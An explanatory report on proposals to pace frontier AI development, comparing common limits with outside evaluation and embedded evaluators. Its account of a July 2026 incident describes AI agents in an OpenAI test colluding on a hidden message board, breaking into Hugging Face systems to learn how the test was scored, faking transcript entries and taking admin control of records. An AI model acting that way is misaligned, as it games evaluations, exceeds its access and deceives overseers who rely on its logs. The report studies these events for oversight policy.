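# Common limits on frontier AI development: why they are harder to agree, check and enforce than outside evaluation

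## What a common limit is, and how it differs from outside evaluation

A common limit on AI development is a restriction that several developers or states jointly accept and that binds each of them. Outside evaluation means that people who do not work for a developer test or inspect its models and practices. In the autumn of 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, called for both. They wanted to slow the growth of AI capabilities without necessarily stopping it, because they thought models were gaining abilities faster than people were learning to understand and control them. They call this slowing "pacing". Both companies promised to admit outside evaluators, and Anthropic had begun working with some by the end of November. By early December, there was still no limit binding several developers.

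### How companies build frontier models

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as the four biggest laboratories. The group has no clear boundary, since Meta and several Chinese companies also train large models. People who favor a limit disagree about whether it has to cover them.

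Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a deliberately simplified account of how such a company works in a post that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. The company builds a very large computer and uses it to pretrain a model, training it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of data. Particular skills emerge as the model's predictions improve, without anyone writing them in, and the developer often discovers them only afterwards. Later, in post-training, the company shapes and extends what the model can do, for instance by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes pretraining as the slowest and most expensive part, which is one reason why people who want to limit development often consider limiting pretraining first.

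Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers. Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they actually achieve, and the running time. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP if they ran at 40% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

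Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. It is "full" when no human takes part. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic did not think the industry had reached that point but warned that it could come before most institutions were ready. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the partial form had begun across the industry. Recursive self-improvement matters for designing a limit because a developer whose models do much of the research may need far less time between model generations.

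### Caps, rate limits and gates

A cap limits the size or strength of a model. In the simplest case, the parties would agree that nobody trains a model with more than, say, 10^27 FLOP. A cap on strength is harder to specify. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. They gave no figure, and they expect the limit to rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

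A rate limit restricts how fast developers may advance AI capabilities, without capping the level they eventually reach. The clearest current example is a waiting period, a fixed time during which a developer may not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese summary of Amodei's latest essay, Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for security and safety research, and Amodei wants a law that sets a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days and lets a regulator extend it. A waiting period doesn't limit how much stronger each model is than the one before, but it does limit how often a new model can help build the next. With a 90-day wait, that can happen about four times a year, compared with about 26 times with a 14-day wait.

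A gate is a limit that stays in place until developers reach a safety milestone. Pachocki proposed one on 22 November. Developers would commit not to pass an agreed level of capability until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour to some concrete standard. Capability would be measured partly by how well their models predict text. Amodei has also asked for a gate, to be operated by a public authority. According to Mynavi News's summary, the authority could block the training or release of a model that had reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards.

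Real proposals mix these forms. Altman and Brockman's rising ceiling would become a gate once someone specified which safety improvements justify raising it. The distinction still matters because it determines what happens when nobody acts. A waiting period ends on its own and development resumes, whereas a gate stays closed until someone with the authority to judge declares the milestone met. This gives the waiting developers a strong incentive to argue about who the judge should be.

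### Agreeing, checking and punishing

Whatever its form, a proposed limit has to meet three conditions: the parties can agree on it, they can check that each of them complies, and someone can punish a breach.

Agreeing on a common limit means settling who takes part, which quantity they restrict and at what level. Anthropic said in June, as Fortune reported, that it would favour a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions. That condition is sensible for a company that would lose by stopping alone, but the company also gives up nothing by announcing it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, says the blog dismissed the statement at the time as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse.

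Checking, or verification, means gathering evidence to judge whether another party is keeping to the limit. Scientific American reported that Anthropic, in its June proposal, took the view that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and there was a credible way to show that they had slowed. Neither condition covers what happens to a company that joins and then cheats.

Enforcement means imposing consequences that leave a company worse off for breaking a limit. Even perfect checking deters nobody without a penalty, and the weaker the checking, the larger the penalty must be. Suppose a company expects to gain $10 billion from a secret training run, would keep the gain even if exposed, and has a one-in-five chance of being exposed. The penalty must exceed $50 billion to deter it, since a fifth of $50 billion equals the expected gain. If the chance of exposure were four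 in five, the penalty would only have to exceed $12.5 billion. Poor checking therefore requires penalties so heavy that few governments would impose them.

Companies can agree on commitments without making them enforceable. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six leading American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on self-regulation and oversight. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Amodei has since argued, according to UA.News, that only a law can secure widespread compliance.

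### Why one developer can start evaluation and cannot start a limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, built his September plan around this difference. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. These are outside evaluators with continuing access to a developer's systems and staff, much like an employee's. Limits among companies would need coordination across the industry, in some cases with government support, and worldwide limits would need coordination between governments.

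An outside evaluation can start once a developer and an evaluating organisation agree on terms; no one else has to agree. The evaluators then examine things that already exist, by questioning the model, reading training records and interviewing employees. One clear finding can be enough to act on. If a model deceives its testers in a documented case, that shows it is capable of deception, and the developer can repair the fault and its customers can take precautions whether or not any rival has been inspected.

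Outside evaluation still has drawbacks. Evaluators with wide access see trade secrets, and the commentator Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, blames this for what he judges to be a retreat from the full access that the companies had promised. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that companies control the arrangement themselves until they settle and publish the measures they are committing to. These problems may make an evaluation weak, but they do not stop a willing company from beginning one.

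The number of developers a common limit must include depends on how long it lasts. If three leading companies pause development for six months while a fourth, four months behind them, continues at its old pace, the fourth ends up two months ahead, and the most capable model is more capable than it was before the pause. A two-week limit needs to include only the few companies at the front, while a two-year limit must include everyone who could get there within two years. Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, since any further delay would let those projects pull ahead.

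Checking a limit is also a different task from checking a model. A single log file can prove that a company broke a ban on training, but to prove that it kept the ban, an inspector would have to know about every computer on which the company or its contractors might have trained something. As a small example, Anthropic says it recently moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training begins. On the 14-day wait, the author adds that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as making models stronger, which it suspends, and which counts as safety research, which it continues. He is openly hostile to Anthropic, but his objection does not depend on the company's motives. He also supplies the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed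 a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, and because a false statement there carries legal risk, he believes that something really did move.

Embedded evaluators could help verify a common limit, and Amodei calls them the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. They might well confirm from inside a company that a declared training run has not begun, but they can't report on a competitor that has not let them in. A common limit would therefore need other instruments as well as evaluation, though a developer can set up evaluation before any limit exists.

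Secret cheating by a rival also does more harm to an honest company under a limit than under outside evaluation. If a rival hides a dangerous model from its own evaluators, the findings at the honest company are still just as useful. If a rival secretly breaches a limit, the honest company falls behind in the race, and the more faithfully it has complied, the further behind it falls. It ends up worse off than if it had never signed. Altman and Brockman describe a mild version of this in OpenAI's statement of 30 November. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what they call a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. They don't quantify the effect, and short pauses may do a company fairly little harm. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning its delay made the news, though Tech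 Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that same day.

Companies can and do slow down alone for some weeks. Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a former Trump official who opposes a slowdown, publicly dared Anthropic and OpenAI to do so. But a company acting alone cannot guarantee that others will slow down too, and it may end its own pause whenever it likes.

Amodei expects the same order of difficulty between governments. According to the Los Angeles Times, he ranked possible agreements with rival states by feasibility. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses came first, followed by joint testing of models before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and finally a general slowdown or pause. This is one executive's judgement, but it fits the reasoning above, since with each step a government would have to give up more while relying on evidence that is harder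 to obtain.

### An offer accepted in a day, and one still open

Events in the autumn of 2026 followed this pattern closely. Amodei published his first essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. According to Berkowitz, Altman wrote at 12:30 p.m. that day that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. He also called the plan for embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow suit. By the end of November, Amodei (2026) had reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators had begun.

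General support for going slower came just as quickly. Musk endorsed the essay within about an hour and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so that evening, but their endorsements did not produce a limit.

When Pachocki proposed common limits ten weeks later, Altman immediately backed him. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric*, a Reuters report from the same day, named no other developer that had accepted the proposal, and The Vanguard USA (2026) found none in OpenAI's post or TechCrunch's coverage. Other companies' reactions concerned the use of perplexity as the metric. Microsoft's AI chief said that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

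The position had not visibly changed by early December. On 30 November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, was still urging Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, a step that would come well before accepting a ceiling on them. The same day, Amodei proposed his waiting period, which is a different limit, and Altman and Brockman restated OpenAI's limit. On 3 December, UA.News compared the two companies' plans and presented them as separate proposals.

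After eleven days, no company had publicly accepted the proposal, but that doesn't mean they had refused, and they may be talking in private. They also had little to accept because, as Mint noted, Pachocki had named neither a first limit nor a date for it to take effect. By contrast, a company that agrees to outside evaluation can start by inviting evaluators in. Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reported that Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever had already suggested in May 2023 that leading developers might agree collectively to limit the growth of AI capability. Three and a half years later, OpenAI still had not named a first limit.

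## What outside evaluators can check, and what they cannot

Outside evaluators can report only on what a developer lets them see. In the simplest arrangement, they give a finished model questions and tasks, much as a customer would, and record what it can do and what it refuses to do. In 2024, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes ran their first joint pre-release test, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 36% of the apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks. It also gave answers it should have withheld when testers used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions). Such a test covers only one model at one moment, and it reveals little about how the company trained that model and nothing about stronger models that the company uses internally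 and has not submitted for testing.

An audit of a risk report goes further. Developers write these reports to argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and an auditor judges whether the argument holds. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has audited several of Anthropic's. For a pilot in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In spring 2026 it examined Anthropic's argument about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, could lead to a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private evidence, which included five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions. An auditor with this material can find a weak step in the company's reasoning,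 but still relies on an account the company wrote.

### Six days inside OpenAI

An investigation after an incident starts from raw records instead. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail what they could and could not learn.

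Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had agreed with the company beforehand on seven questions, which covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, and whether they had concealed their actions or worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

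The original plan allowed two days. The team first worked from about 285 transcripts, which recorded individual agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of intrusion. The team pointed out that this selection might be incomplete, and OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. These came from a broader search for every agent that had used a message board the agents had improvised. To test the new set, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

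This evidence let METR establish that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on the board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, rather than at stealing its answers.

The team could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it, so it could not see whether the model would repeat the behaviour or do something worse. It could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. Just before reaching the agreement, METR had set out what a thorough investigation needs. As The Decoder summarised it, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read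 complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, METR got the transcripts, with small gaps, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but it did not get access to the main model or a search of the training data.

The records were not fully reliable. Around 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, though METR found only small and obvious examples. Agents had also gained administrative control of a system holding the message board before OpenAI copied it, so METR could not rule out deletions made in between. There were more than a thousand transcripts, most of them very long and often many millions of tokens, which was too much for people to read in six days. The team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the incident. The model made mistakes that the investigators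 missed for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could say whether a cut mattered, and it reported that, apart from cases noted in the text, no cut removed anything important to its conclusions. But its private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR stands by its conclusions, but it admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing. Even honest investigators have a reason to be gentle when they depend on companies for future invitations.

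### The bank examiner as a model

Embedded evaluators are meant to be in place before anything goes wrong. In his September essay, Amodei said they should verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how models are trained as well as how they turn out. He cited banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic later explained that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, so regulators put examiners inside it to spot dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

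The most important difference is authority. A bank does not choose its examiner, who works for a regulator that can demand records and order the bank to change its behaviour. Anthropic chose METR, which cannot order it to do anything. But American bank examiners generally keep their findings confidential, while METR is allowed to publish. Outside evaluation of AI therefore relies on publicity in place of a regulator's orders, which makes publication rights unusually important.

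Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Anthropic has six embedded evaluators, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's internal documents. His view is a vendor's opinion and isn't based on a study of the arrangement, but METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that the volume of material is a real problem.

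### What the companies delivered

In September, Amodei promised evaluators "employee-like access" and the freedom to publish key findings without the company's editorial control. Ten days after Altman matched that promise, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set out seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them.

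Negotiations were harder than the promises had suggested. In *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, unnamed people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publications. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. One of the sources said that Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted within days.

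Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing what it had to leave out. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom for now. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

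OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of post-training that works by trial and reward. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive source code, training data and intermediate versions of models if their task requires it.

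Employees can move around a company and learn things in ways that these assessors can't. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, explains that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors may ask to speak with more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

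Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the partners but judged that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge, and the pilot's terms support that judgment. His criticism of the whole industry is too broad, because METR's access at Anthropic is fairly close to an employee's. Many employees of a large company can't read customers' data or its lawyers' advice either, so the only serious gap in METR's access is model architecture.

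Mowshowitz blames trade secrets for the gap, and they do explain a good part of it. Clubic reported that Anthropic withholds its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, and OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for limiting quotations in August. But both companies have valuable secrets, and one gave evaluators much more access than the other, so secrecy cannot be the whole explanation.

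OpenAI's rule on conversations with staff suggests a motive besides protecting its technology. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. The rule covers every remark an employee makes, including those that contain no trade secret. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, and a company facing such a suit has reason to be careful about informal statements. No public evidence shows that the lawsuit shaped the rule. Comparing the redactions in the first reports with the evaluators' comments on them would help show whether OpenAI is protecting its technology or its reputation.

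### Laws that give outsiders a right to look

All these arrangements depend on the company's consent. The White House Accord, which OpenAI cites in support of its pilot, includes independent assessments of safety controls but has no legal force. Under the European Union's AI Act, however, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to source code. It has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

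The Act's duties mainly concern models that a company places on the European market. They may well not cover a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratories in California, which matters a great deal for any limit on using new models in research. The Act provides for inspection, with a penalty for refusing, but it sets no common limit to check, such as a capability at which developers must stop or a waiting period between models.

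Amodei wants American law to go further. Three of the five principles in his November essay concern risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz supports independent audits but doubts that a legal requirement will achieve much if companies treat it as paperwork. He accuses Anthropic of writing one framework to satisfy SB 53, a California transparency law, while keeping a separate policy that it takes more seriously. It is much harder to write a law that requires companies to be candid than one that requires them to let auditors in.

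### What evaluators could certify about a limit

OpenAI's current assessors are examining how models behave, not how much the company trains. But people with similar access could also check several facts that a common limit would depend on, beginning with the date training starts. Pretraining a frontier model occupies a large share of a company's chips for weeks, and many employees know about it. Evaluators could compare the records of the software that assigns work to chips with the files that training produces, and talk to the engineers. The agreement would have to define the start carefully, since developers run small trials all the time and could describe the early weeks of a large run as another trial.

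Computing records allow a stronger check, because evaluators can compare the recorded chip-hours with the total available at the site. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, or 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its records account for 95% of them. The missing 5% is 3.6 million chip-hours. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, that is enough for about 5 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden training. A 100-day run on all 100,000 chips would need nearly seventy times as much. Evaluators could therefore leave a fair amount unexplained and still rule out a hidden frontier run at that site in that month. They would have to keep checking, because small gaps add up over the months.

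Anthropic treats its computing power and training details as commercially sensitive, according to Clubic, but an evaluator could examine the figures in private and publish only whether the total computing power was below the limit.

Internal use of a model is harder to certify. Under a waiting period, evaluators would have to know whether staff or other AI agents had used a new model to help build later ones. Access logs can show who used the model and when, but not whether a given experiment fell under an exemption for safety research. Evaluators can judge that better if they can question researchers freely than if they may speak only to approved employees. In the July incident, agents faked parts of their own transcripts, so logs meant to prove compliance would have to be kept where the models they describe can't alter them.

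### Why they cannot vouch for anyone else

Evaluators with a list of a company's chips could choose hours of computing at random and trace them back to the jobs that used them, much as METR drew a random sample from the message board when it checked its data in August. A data centre missing from the list would never appear in the sample. In August, METR also learned from references in the transcripts that some agents had communicated through outside services its main dataset did not cover. An undeclared data centre might likewise leave traces in contracts, invoices or staff conversations, and good evaluators could catch a careless company that way. But a company that meant to cheat could do the work through a partner whose accounts the evaluators have no right to see.

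One organisation can examine several competing companies, but only if each agrees. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models for a report published in May 2026, and that each approved which of its private evidence METR could disclose. SpaceXAI was not among them. METR now also has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could check both against the same standard.

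Rules against leaks make this harder. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees, according to Clubic. The Indian Express reported that negotiators have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. Each team could still publish a verdict on the company it knows. But if a team at one company found a hint that a rival company was cheating, it might not be allowed to tell the people who could check.

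The evaluators' access can also end too soon. Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, while a common limit might have to last for years. A company about to break a limit would have a strong reason not to renew the evaluators' access. The other companies could take that as a warning, but they would no longer have anyone inside to tell them what happened next.

When the evaluator and the developer are in different countries, the company's consent may not be enough. A Chinese developer could hardly give an American nonprofit access to its computing records without its government's approval, and a company in California would likewise need the US government's approval to admit Chinese inspectors. Amodei acknowledges that it would be hard to verify authoritarian governments' compliance. If a government refuses to admit inspectors, other governments have to get their evidence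 from things they can observe from outside or control through trade, above all chips.

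## The view that developers should slow down together under law

People who want developers to slow down together know how hard it would be for companies and states to check one another. They argue that governments should start building the means to do so now, because AI capabilities may soon grow faster than anyone can study them. Many of the view's best-known supporters work for frontier developers and want to keep building AI, but under rules that slow every leading company at once, so that careful companies don't fall behind.

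### What the employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may need more time, in their view, but every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once.

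The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option to slow down later rather than a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, in *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the list. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google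 DeepMind's. Those percentages are a poor guide to opinion among researchers because they are based on LinkedIn headcounts, which include every kind of job. Mowshowitz believes that a much larger share of the best-known people signed. He also noted SpaceXAI's conspicuous absence, which matters because a voluntary agreement would not bind a company that stayed out.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories disagreed about a good deal. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to "start designing these mechanisms voluntarily", before the government became involved. Danny Sawyer, a senior research scientist at Google, expects pacing to be extremely difficult and thinks a careless attempt could do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather people plan an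 attempt methodically than improvise one in a crisis. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wants the industry to slow down by moving more of its effort into safety, not by doing less research.

All of them could sign because the request covers only preparation, so their signatures are not evidence that they support a limit. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, made the best argument for preparing. She called pacing a heavy-handed measure that may never be necessary, but said nobody could safely invent it during an emergency because it is hard to design and a bad version could make things worse. Her argument should persuade even someone who thinks the present speed is fine. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the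 statement as progress but complained of its soft wording and wanted the signatories to ask for an option to stop.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons.

Amodei believes, first, that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI models have become better at helping to build their successors. Independent evidence supports the acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The cause is less certain. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes its own speed-up mainly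 to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. If that holds for other companies, restricting the use of AI in research would slow development less than Amodei hopes, at least for now.

His second reason is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei concedes that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he argues that a more capable group of agents, with goals as far from their developer's intentions, could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is his own judgement, and his argument includes no calculation to support it. His claim that other companies should not treat the incident as OpenAI's failure alone is better supported, because similar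 but milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei did not always think that slowing down would help. He says the pause that others called for in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them to learn how to control later models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided that developers spent it on alignment, which is the work of making a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

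Amodei's three steps are embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments. The second step covers common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He doesn't insist on this order, and he wants to seek agreement while also holding rivals back. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists his measures for holding them back, which are export controls on chips, tighter security at American laboratories and action against distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. He had proposed an alliance of democracies before. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the same plan in an essay he published in June, with democracies cooperating mainly among themselves and using supply chains and export controls to shut autocracies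 out.

### A law with five parts

In November, Amodei proposed a law for companies with models at or near the frontier. Mynavi News gives the fullest account of its five principles. Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. A government body or government-approved private testers would test and audit the models. Companies would have to accept embedded evaluators and wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Safety standards would rise as models grew more capable.

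Starting the duties at training and internal use matters because it would close a gap the European Union's AI Act may leave for models a company keeps for its own researchers. Amodei would also let the authorities, under clear procedures, stop a company from training such a model or using it internally if it posed an unacceptable risk to society.

The federal law would set a minimum, and in many areas states could demand more. Companies would also remain liable under existing civil law, so one that had obeyed every AI rule could still have to pay for damage if it had failed to take proper care. Without that provision, companies might do only what the rules require, even when they knew of a danger the rules did not cover. The timing was probably deliberate, though Amodei's motives can only be inferred. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) linked the proposal to the Democrats' coming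 control of Congress in January.

Amodei still rejects a full stop. In the November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The first two reasons depend on the third, since large benefits do not justify continuing if nobody knows how to avoid a catastrophe, and a democracy gains little by being the first to build a system it cannot control. Amodei and the people who want a complete stop may therefore agree that nobody should build an unsafe AI, but disagree about whether anyone knows how to build a safe one.

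Amodei also explains why Anthropic acts before any law requires it to, an idea he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Embedded evaluators could plausibly spread this way, because they can attract employees and customers. A slowdown seems much less likely to, since a company that copies one gives up progress that would also have attracted employees and customers. Amodei admits that commercial competition driving companies to cut corners is very real, so it makes sense that he relies on law for the speed limit.

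### How OpenAI's position differs

After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden itself against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). When OpenAI endorsed the employees' statement, it said pacing would be needed at "some point in the future" and expected the US government to lead the work. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* still listed building an automated AI researcher as part of the company's first goal. OpenAI wanted the researcher to help with alignment work while people stayed involved in the process of self-improvement.

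By 22 November Pachocki was asking developers to accept a limit directly, one they would be "committed to not crossing", in words quoted by The Vanguard USA. Such a commitment could begin without a new law. Altman and Brockman published a statement a week later, hours after Amodei presented his proposals for legislation. Their statement leaves open how limits would be enforced and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

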